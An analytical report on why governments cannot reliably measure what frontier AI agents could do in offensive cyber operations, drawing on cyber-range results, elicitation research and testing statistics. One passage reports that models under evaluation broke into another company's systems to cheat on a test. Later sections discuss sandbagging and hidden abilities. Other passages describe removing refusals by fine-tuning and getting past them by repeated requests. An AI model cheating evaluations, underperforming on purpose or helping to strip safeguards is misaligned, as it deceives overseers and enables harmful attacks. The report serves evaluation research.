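# Why states may not know what their own AI can do in offensive cyber operations

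## What does it mean for a state not to know its own AI cyber capability?

An offensive cyber operation means breaking into someone else's computer systems to steal information, or to disrupt, alter or destroy something that depends on them. Armed forces and intelligence services run such operations, mostly in secret, and most follow a similar course. The operators first study the target from outside (reconnaissance), then find a way in, such as a stolen password, a deceptive email or a software flaw the owner has not fixed. This first access usually gives them little, perhaps one employee's account. From there they gather passwords and permissions, move from machine to machine towards the systems that matter (lateral movement) and try to stay unnoticed, sometimes for months. Finally, they carry out the operation's purpose, such as copying files or stopping a production line. A mistake or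 an alert defender can end the operation at any stage.

Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but an AI agent can now do a good part of it. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model act. The model by itself only produces text. The scaffold runs that text as commands on a computer, returns the output to the model, keeps notes, and lets the model try something else when a command fails. After thousands of repetitions of this loop, the agent may have worked its way through a network much as a human intruder would.

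In real attacks, AI has so far mostly provided cheap labour. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the defensive arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had seen agents make attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to run since September. The attacks exploited old weaknesses, and the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker lacked.

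A government with access to a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may not be able to find out what that model could do as an agent for the government's own operators.

### One model, three quantities

"AI cyber capability" can mean the best a model could do, the best the state's own people have gotten it to do, or what the state could achieve against a particular defended target on a particular day. A state can know a lot about one of these and almost nothing about the others.

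Suppose a state has a frontier model and a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. Its engineers build an agent and run it ten times. The agent takes over the whole network in three of the runs.

The case is close to a real one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a test range, The Last Ones, that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The news site Yellow reported in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model did so in 6 of 10.

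The state can be fairly sure of the model's demonstrated performance, which is what its own people have got from the model. It knows that its agent can take over this network, because the agent did so three times in ten runs. It knows the success rate much less well. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that generative AI is nondeterministic, meaning that identical inputs may produce different outputs. Ten runs are therefore a small sample, and three successes are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%. By the same arithmetic, AISI's two scores of 3 and 6 could differ by luck alone, but a real improvement is the more likely explanation because the newer checkpoint also completed an industrial control range that no earlier model had passed.

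More runs would narrow the range, but they would not reveal the model's ceiling, which is the best it could do with the best elicitation available. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, through prompts, tools, compute, software or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it could do with the best possible elicitation. A thousand runs with the same scaffold would give the state a precise success rate for that scaffold, but would not show how well the model could do with a better one.

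A test can easily understate what a model can do if its token budget is too small. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, and the budget is the number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt before the tester stops it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved a harder AISI range every time, and that the median run used 73.1 million tokens. A tester who had capped each attempt at 70 million tokens would have stopped about half of those runs early and counted them as failures.

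The refusal training and filters that stop a released model from helping with attacks can also hide its ability. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round refusals, its Astra model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A state that tests the public version of a model may be measuring how often it refuses, and would need a version without these safeguards to measure what it can do.

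So the three successes are a lower bound. The true capability is at least that high, but the successes don't show how much higher it is.

Operational capability is what a state's people, models, access and tools can together achieve against a particular defended target at a particular time. Much of it loses its value once the state reveals it or the target changes. For example, an agent may depend on a software flaw that the target's owner could patch the next day.

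An AI will often be less capable in a real operation than in a test. A live target may have staff who watch for intruders and remove them, and skill at breaking in does not guarantee skill at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, recorded a rise from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while the score for evasion rose only from 51% to 52%.

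But a real target may also be easier to break into than the test. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that in most cases they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Human operators can also supply what the model lacks. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, listed niche skills, work on cyber-physical systems (computers that control machinery) and insiders as areas where people may keep an advantage over AI. A state that has both an AI agent and an insider with access to the target's servers can do more than the agent's test score suggests.

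Even a simple result, such as 3 successes in 10 runs on a test range, can mean different things against a real target. Suppose the true rate on the range is exactly 30%. If the state can try five times against the target, and each try independently has the same 30% chance, the chance of at least one success is 83%. If the first failure alerts the defenders, the state has only one try, and its chance of success may be below 30%. The state can't learn from the ten test runs which of these situations it will face.

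### Self-uncertainty and its neighbours

A state "knows" its AI cyber capability when the officials who have to make decisions can get a reliable answer about it from someone. When they cannot, the state has self-uncertainty, meaning doubt about its own capability.

Uncertainty about a rival's capability is more familiar, and governments maintain intelligence services to reduce it. In that case, the information usually exists and the rival is hiding it. A state can be uncertain about its own AI's capability without anyone hiding anything, because the information may not exist yet if no one has built a better scaffold or paid for a longer run.

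Self-uncertainty also differs from private information, which is something relevant that one side knows and the other does not. Many theories of bargaining and war assume that each state knows its own strength and has to guess at its opponent's. A state in that position can reveal its strength, conceal it or bluff. The state with three successes in ten can conceal the test result, but it cannot reveal or conceal the model's ceiling because it does not know what that ceiling is.

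Overconfidence is a wrong belief held firmly. For example, a minister might hear that "the AI took over the network" and conclude, without any doubt, that it would work on a foreign ministry next week. Someone this sure sees no need for the further tests that people who know they are unsure may request. A government can easily have doubtful engineers and a confident minister, and it then matters how much of the engineers' doubt reaches the minister.

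Not knowing a capability is most often confused with knowing that it is unreliable. If the state had run its agent a thousand times and it had succeeded in 600, the agent would still fail often, but the state would know the success rate to within about three percentage points. A planner can work with that rate. Three independent tries at 60% give a 94% chance of at least one success, and if that is too low, the planner can look for another method. The state with three successes in ten has only a rough estimate of the odds in its own test, and no measured odds for a better scaffold or a live target.

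### Why the question became pressing in 2026

While models could do little, it hardly mattered that nobody knew their exact capability. In January 2024 the NCSC expected the threat up to 2025 to come from improvements to existing techniques, with AI helping attackers do reconnaissance and trick people. According to a summary by the compliance firm ISMS.online, the agency later judged a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber-attack" unlikely before 2027.

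Test results began to cast doubt on that picture in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Two months later the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. The British trade body techUK reported AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At that pace, capabilities grow eightfold in a year, up from a little less than threefold, so a state that reviews its models once a year is relying on a very outdated assessment by the time of the next review.

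On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that is much better protected than The Last Ones and has no deliberately planted way in. The agents began with a connection to the network but no login credentials for its domains. They had to recover the stored, scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research division, which would give them control of that division's Windows machines. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost a median of $168.

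AISI had spent five months building the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI is a state body and had early access to the model and to versions without safeguards, but it still underestimated the model's capability. GCHQ may have better tests that it does not discuss publicly, so the episode does not show what the British state as a whole knew.

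The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh told organisations that progress in frontier models had changed their risk calculus. He was writing for defenders, but his judgements apply equally to a state trying to work out what its own agents could do. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news report, quoted the main ones. The agency saw "a significant step up in cyber capability" in demonstrated performance, but denied that the results were "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", which is a claim about operations. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some proportion of British company networks, though probably not without being detectable. AISI called its own findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

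Those hedges look right given how the test worked. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but nobody to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. All three made the task easier than a live operation. But Zorz reported AISI's view that better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve the results. The test may therefore overstate capability in some ways and understate it in others, and nobody has measured by how much.

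Other testers had given a different impression of the same model. Irregular thought GPT-6 Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The tests differed, so both findings may well be correct. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A government choosing between these assessments would have no agreed standard to apply. GAO reported in November 2026 that there were no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

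### Threatening, holding back and using

The doubt matters because governments have to act on some estimate or other, and three decisions depend on it.

One decision is whether to make a threat. Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening to retaliate against whoever commits it. It depends on credibility, which is how far the target believes the state can and will carry out the threat. Officials who have seen three successes in ten attempts would be making a threat they might fail to carry out.

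Officials deciding whether to use an AI agent against a rival's network might hold back because the agent could fail and expose them, or because it could succeed and use up a perishable capability they would rather save for a crisis. They might also fear that the agent can do more than they have seen, and would go beyond the system they had chosen.

The last decision is whether to use the agent in a particular operation. The commander needs an estimate of what the agent can do against one target on one day, but may have to give the order when the only evidence is ten runs on a simulated network.

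## How much can a model's hacking ability rise after it is built?

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. Two teams with the same weights can get very different results if one lets the model work longer, gives it better tools and supporting software (a "scaffold"), or lets it try more often. A team with its own copy of the weights can also train the model further. The gains from longer runs are the best measured, and for hacking they are large. The gains from better scaffolds and further training are harder to measure, and two careful studies found little gain from either.

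### Longer runs

Breaking into a network takes a lot of trial and error, and every step uses tokens. A long run also needs a suitable scaffold, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The usual solution is compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely helped much because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake.

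In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed. AISI and Irregular had each rerun some of their private hacking tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. At AISI, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but used 25 times as many extra tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

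*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained puzzles where the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, though the paper counted a model as improving if its success rate was rising by as little as one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

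The gain looks larger when measured by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI sets that rate at 80%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the frontier time horizon from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14. The second figure is less certain and probably involves some extrapolation. In the task suite that AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described, the longest task took an expert 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more.

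Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI found that the trend in horizons among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten an eight-month doubling time to five months.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar effect using 291 of its own tasks and help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. Lyptus measured the horizon at a 50% success rate, so its hours are not comparable with AISI's.

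Agents can complete longer tasks when they have a larger token budget, because longer tasks use more tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared it with the time a skilled person would need. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that would take a person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks, and billions on week-long ones. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the most like a real operation.

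Results on The Last Ones, a simulated network, show that a small token budget can hide a model's ability to complete a long attack. The network has four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. The agent starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimated that these would take a person 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. No model that AISI tested completed all 32 steps with a budget below 30 million tokens.

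A government could easily afford long runs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A run with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, though it got much less far. Testers' costs come from repeating such runs over many tasks.

The gains may run out even on this range. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps with 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to complete more with a larger budget. But McFadyen and colleagues found that a newer version levelled off before reaching the token limit, at an average that was high but still short of 32.

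### Extending the line

AISI illustrates the problem with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The second budget is 25 times the first, which is about 4.6 doublings. Success rises by 25 points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If success follows the logarithm exactly, then

success rate (%) ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(tokens ÷ 2 million)

One more doubling, to 100 million tokens, gives about 35%.

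The formula gives 0% at about 1 million tokens and 100% at about 400 billion, and it gives impossible values outside that range. A real curve must flatten as it approaches 100%, and it may flatten long before that.

There is some evidence that the gains shrink as an agent uses more tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving, but at the largest budgets each doubling added less than the one before. The study measured performance in Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Making fresh attempts and keeping the best one gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets every system was gaining less than that, so fresh attempts might have been a better use of the last tokens.

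In AISI's tests on difficult tasks, the average cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose again. AISI had expected this, because in some runs the model makes a mistake it can't recover from or follows a dead end, and more tokens only prolong the failure.

The line could just as easily be too low for a particular target, because it averages over many tasks and a state planning an operation usually cares about one network. If an agent needs 60 million tokens to get through that network, a budget of 50 million produces no successes, while a budget of 100 million may produce many. An estimate of 35% is a fair first guess, but it could easily be too high or too low.

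### Work that longer runs do not improve

McFadyen and colleagues also gave six models larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside security.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tokens per attempt | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
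| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |

The gains in software are small partly because testers already allow long runs there, so the starting budget is large. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where scores barely moved although the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work. An agent can run a program or test an exploit, but it has no such check when answering a medical question.

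Hacking performance probably improves so much with longer runs because an agent can check whether many of its steps worked. For example, a stolen password either works or fails. But an agent on a live network may get no sign that a defender has noticed it, so extra tokens may improve its stealth much less than its ability to break in. AISI's testers also helped the agents by telling them whether they had completed the task. An agent searching a foreign network for a particular document might have no such signal to stop.

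### Many attempts

A team can also use its tokens on several short attempts instead of one long one. In AISI's illustration, the 50 million tokens for one long run would be enough for 25 attempts of 2 million each. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of solving the same task, the chance of at least one success would be 72%, compared with 30% for the long run. But a 5% average over many tasks could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, in which case 25 attempts would be no better than one.

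McFadyen and colleagues tried splitting a fixed budget into ten attempts on their five benchmarks, but not on the hacking tasks. On TerminalBench, the closest of the five to hacking, average success rose from 66% to 72%. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse, because they made better use of one long run.

When a model makes several attempts in parallel, a person or program must also recognise which one worked. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that this limited the gains for ten leading models, which could produce a right answer among several without selecting it. It also found that performance levelled off as runs got longer. Selection is probably less of a problem in hacking, because running an exploit can show whether it works.

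A model can still need very many attempts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimated that gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download, would need 367 tries to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. A well-resourced attacker might manage that many while searching open-source code for flaws in private, but the number would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay hidden on a live system.

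### Scaffolds, tools and prompts

Google's Project Naptime is the best-known early demonstration that a scaffold can raise a model's hacking ability without retraining. In 2024 Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 tested whether language models could find and exploit flaws in small programs, and they did badly. Google's security team Project Zero thought the test gave the models too little to work with, so Naptime gave them a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python, room to reason at length and several separate tries. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests, where the attacker makes a program write past the end of its allotted memory, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder set of memory flaws.

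Naptime grew into Big Sleep. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, credit Big Sleep as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They also point to a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025, so at least one state's hackers have already put work into scaffolding.

A test by METR, a research non-profit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, gives reason to doubt that gains like Naptime's are common. In 2024, GPT-4 with a simple scaffold succeeded on 30% of 195 tasks. METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing and editing files. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on human ratings, choose the best. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two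 public scaffolds, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so a poor choice of scaffold can easily lower a score by accident.

This result is still useful evidence, but weaker than it was in 2024. Only two of the 195 tasks were hacking challenges. GPT-4 had also stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, a hundredth of the budget AISI later used, so a scaffold built for very long runs could not have helped it much. METR itself expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

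A state can't simply repeat Naptime's gain, either, because Naptime's basic tools are now standard and any sensible test includes them. Goemans and colleagues think that such tools matter less as models become more competent, but that elaborate systems, such as teams of agents with many tools, can matter more. A result from Lin, Jones and colleagues fits this view. They built ARTEMIS, a scaffold that creates sub-agents, writes their prompts as it runs and sorts the vulnerabilities they report. They tested it against ten security professionals and six existing agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, and it came second overall, with nine valid vulnerabilities. The contest compared whole agents, so the scaffold may not account for all of the lead.

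In earlier RAND research, people who had eight hours and August 2025 models as chatbots still found the harder capture-the-flag challenges very difficult. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that users without security expertise can now solve all of them with an agent. The models also improved over the same period, so the agent scaffold explains only part of the gain, and it is similarly hard to tell how much.

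There is less evidence on prompts alone. The most suggestive result is from Wallace and colleagues, whose models failed on every cyber range unless the testers gave them hints. A hint is a prompt that contains human knowledge of the target, and a state's operators may have plenty of that knowledge. If they do, a test without hints would understate what they and the model could do together.

### Further training

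Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a chosen kind of task. Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they used OpenAI's own best methods. The team gave the model a terminal, security tools and a web browser, then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, rewarding it when it succeeded. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test.

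The training raised the score on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. The score stayed below that of o3, which OpenAI rated well below its "High" level for cyber risk. Training gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a stronger model added less than four points, and so did letting it choose between several possible next steps.

Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in general agent work, so a few hundred hacking challenges were unlikely to fix these problems. In METR's study, OpenAI's own training had taken GPT-4 from 5% in its raw form to 30%, which METR then struggled to improve. Training can add a lot, but by the time a state gets a model, its developer has probably already made most of the easy improvements.

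The gpt-oss study tested one fairly weak model with basic scaffolds and used no real zero-days in its training data. A signals intelligence agency might have better material. Goemans and colleagues use the term "asset gain" for the improvement a model gets from resources its developer never had, such as undisclosed software vulnerabilities and cyber ranges that only a government can use. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. They acknowledge that it is very hard to estimate whether an intelligence agency's files would improve hacking ability to a similar degree, because so few people have access to them.

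### Removing safeguards

Removing a model's safeguards does not make it more capable, but it can change a test score more than anything else a tester does. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested a range of models on Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4%, while the related models Luna and Terra scored 79.5% and 65.8%. Sol refused 90.6% of its runs and succeeded in all the others. It is a highly capable attacker when it does not refuse, and The Decoder reported that it came close to finishing The Last Ones in AISI's tests.

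Refusals are a minor obstacle for someone who has the weights. Wallace and colleagues briefly trained gpt-oss with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general ability. Its hacking scores did not improve, because it had never refused those tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers overcame these refusals by repeating the request a few times. A state that can use a model only through its developer's service depends on the developer to switch the safeguards off.

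### Later checkpoints

A developer may keep training a model after a government has tested it, and the next checkpoint can be noticeably better under the same name. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the first checkpoint. It also solved Cooling Tower, the range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first checkpoint had got stuck in the office part of that network, before it reached the industrial machinery. AISI concluded that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases".

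Developers can also be surprised by their own models. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level. The warning was based on tests from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached only the night before. By the launch, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, though only "with the right tools and access". A government briefed on Astra in July would have had outdated information within weeks.

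A new model sometimes succeeds where extra effort on the old one has not, as on AISI's Zero Energy range. Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that use current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86, and Astra's successful runs were also much cheaper at the same price per token. An agency that spent the summer building a better scaffold for Sol might have gained less than one that waited for Astra. Neither model solved any challenges in Irregular's hardest category.

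## Why do tests show what a model can do but not what it cannot do?

Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the challenges that Irregular labels "Elite". The challenges may have been beyond both models, or Astra may have been capable of solving them with prompts, tools or a budget that the testers didn't try. The score would be zero in either case. If Astra had solved even one challenge, we would know that it could solve that one.

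### The lower-bound argument

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) based a general argument about AI testing, with three premises, on this asymmetry.

An agent that has taken over a network in a test can take over that network, at least with the same model, tools and luck. But the test shows only that the agent can do the task under the conditions it actually met. RAND's researchers saw one model build on progress that a different model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes how OpenAI models under evaluation broke into another company's systems and took information that helped them cheat. A high score earned that way would have shown little about their ability to do the test tasks, although the break-in itself was good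 evidence of hacking ability.

A failure, by contrast, shows only that the testers' methods did not work. AISI warned that Claude Mythos Preview's early failure on the Cooling Tower test did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems, since it never got past the office systems. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI also thought GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its failures on the Zero Energy test, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

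Finally, testers cannot try every combination of prompts, tools, budgets, scaffolds and further training, and some of the best techniques may not exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers have no principled method for telling when they have reached a model's best performance. They also point out that a model with only some of the skills for a task might learn the rest while working on it. On Zero Energy, the Astra models did something close to this when they ran experiments on the network's defences and used what they learned to build tools.

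If this reasoning is right, and it is hard to fault, a test can establish a minimum for a model's capability but not a maximum. A failed test is still evidence that the model lacks a capability, and sometimes strong evidence. Suppose officials think it equally likely that a model can or can't get through a certain network with the best elicitation. If it can, their test team has an 80% chance of finding a setup that works. When the team tries and fails, the probability that the model can do it drops from 50% to about 17%. With a weaker team, which would find a working setup only 30% of the time, it drops only to about 41%. But officials don't know which kind of team they have, so they can't tell how much a failure should lower their estimate.

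Some people who accept this argument aim for a forecast instead of a guarantee. A commenter on the forum post *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* thought that testers would never prove what a model can't do, but could estimate a range for its abilities and act when the upper end crossed an agreed threshold. Another, responding to *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, suggested estimating the upper end roughly by looking at how well models do on the kinds of task their developers trained them on, and assuming they could do equally well on messier work. This is a sensible starting point for hacking, where much of the work is easy to check and so easy to train on. But the commenter assumed that users would use no more compute per task than the developer did in training, and a state might use far more.

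### What would justify an upper bound

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what testers must assume before they can name a level of capability that a model will not exceed. It was written for developers worried about misuse or about the model itself, but its main assumptions also apply to a state measuring what its own AI can do.

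One assumption behind an upper bound on a model's capabilities is that the model and its surroundings stay fixed. A bound for this month's checkpoint and scaffold does not apply to next month's. Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests as methods improve, but this works only while the developer keeps the model secure on its own servers. If the weights are public, the developer would have to anticipate every improvement that researchers anywhere might find. A state is better placed because it can decide when its own operators get a new model or tool. It can therefore keep the setup fixed for a while, but the bound no longer applies after the next upgrade.

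The testers must also be at least as good at elicitation as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who would be outnumbered and probably less skilled. The comparison is much less favourable to the testers when the user is an intelligence agency. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that ordinary evaluators can match a state's hackers, and note that secrecy makes it hard even to know how good those hackers are. A civilian institute's failed attempts therefore can't show that its own country's intelligence service would also fail with the same model. If the service runs the test with the operators who would carry out the operation, the requirement is nearly met, but only for what those operators can do now, and they might do much better after six months of practice.

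Finally, the testers must rule out that the model is performing below its ability. A model may refuse, do badly on purpose (known as sandbagging), or behave differently because it suspects a test. Refusals are usually easy to spot in the record of a run. Deliberate failure is harder to spot because it can look like inability. Redwood Research also worries that a model may underperform unintentionally, because it has learned from human work and imitates how a person would do a task when another approach would suit it better. In one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents worked differently from human experts, checking their scores about eight times as often.

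The main remedy is further training, or fine-tuning, which researchers have tested on models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. *The Elicitation Game* used the same idea to compare ways of recovering the abilities without the password. Fine-tuning worked best and prompting with examples worked fairly well, but directly adjusting the model's internal activity did not work.

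These results are encouraging for a state that can fine-tune the model, but less so for one that can only prompt it. Redwood Research also points out that the researchers knew what they had hidden, so they could tell when they had recovered it. A state looking for an ability that nobody has seen cannot check its results this way. Training may also miss a model that holds back on only a few important tasks. Redwood Research thought the models available at the time were barely capable of such selective sandbagging, but those models were much weaker than the ones states have now.

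A state could probably meet these assumptions well enough to make a narrow claim, such as "our operators can't use this checkpoint to get through this kind of network today". That would be useful to a commander, but a minister could not infer from it what the model could do after a year of investment.

### What ten attempts can establish

Even the narrow claim needs more runs than testers usually make. If an agent's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 26%. Ten failures therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. An agent that succeeds one time in four could still be very useful in an operation that allows several tries.

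| Result | True success rates that fit it (95%) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | up to about 26% |
| 3 of 10 | about 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | about 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | about 78% or more |

The top and bottom rows are one-sided limits, because a rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. The middle rows show the ranges for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints on The Last Ones, and the bottom row is for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Astra succeeded in every attempt, but an agent that fails about one time in five could also have produced that result.

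This part of the uncertainty is the easiest to reduce, because more runs would narrow all of these ranges. An agent would have to fail 59 times in a row to bring the upper limit below 5%, and 299 times to bring it below 1%. At $168 a run, the median cost of Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000, which a government could easily afford.

But the percentages describe one agent on one network. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly. Testers can expect the model to score about 60% on more questions of the same kind, but real targets are not drawn from that set.

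### When a test becomes too easy

A test also stops being informative when a model passes all of it, which testers call saturation. By spring 2026, models had saturated the hardest part of AISI's suite of short hacking tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed its cap of 2.5 million tokens.

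AISI keeps the cap partly because it could not otherwise calculate a time horizon. If a model almost never fails, its success rate never drops to the 80% that marks the horizon. The cap makes models fail often enough to give a figure that AISI can compare across models, but the figure understates what they can do, so officials would be wrong to read it as the models' limit.

Saturation can also make two models look equal when they aren't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that this had misled people about Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on several of the benchmarks first used to compare them. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a large gap in exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Combining about fifteen benchmarks,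 Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

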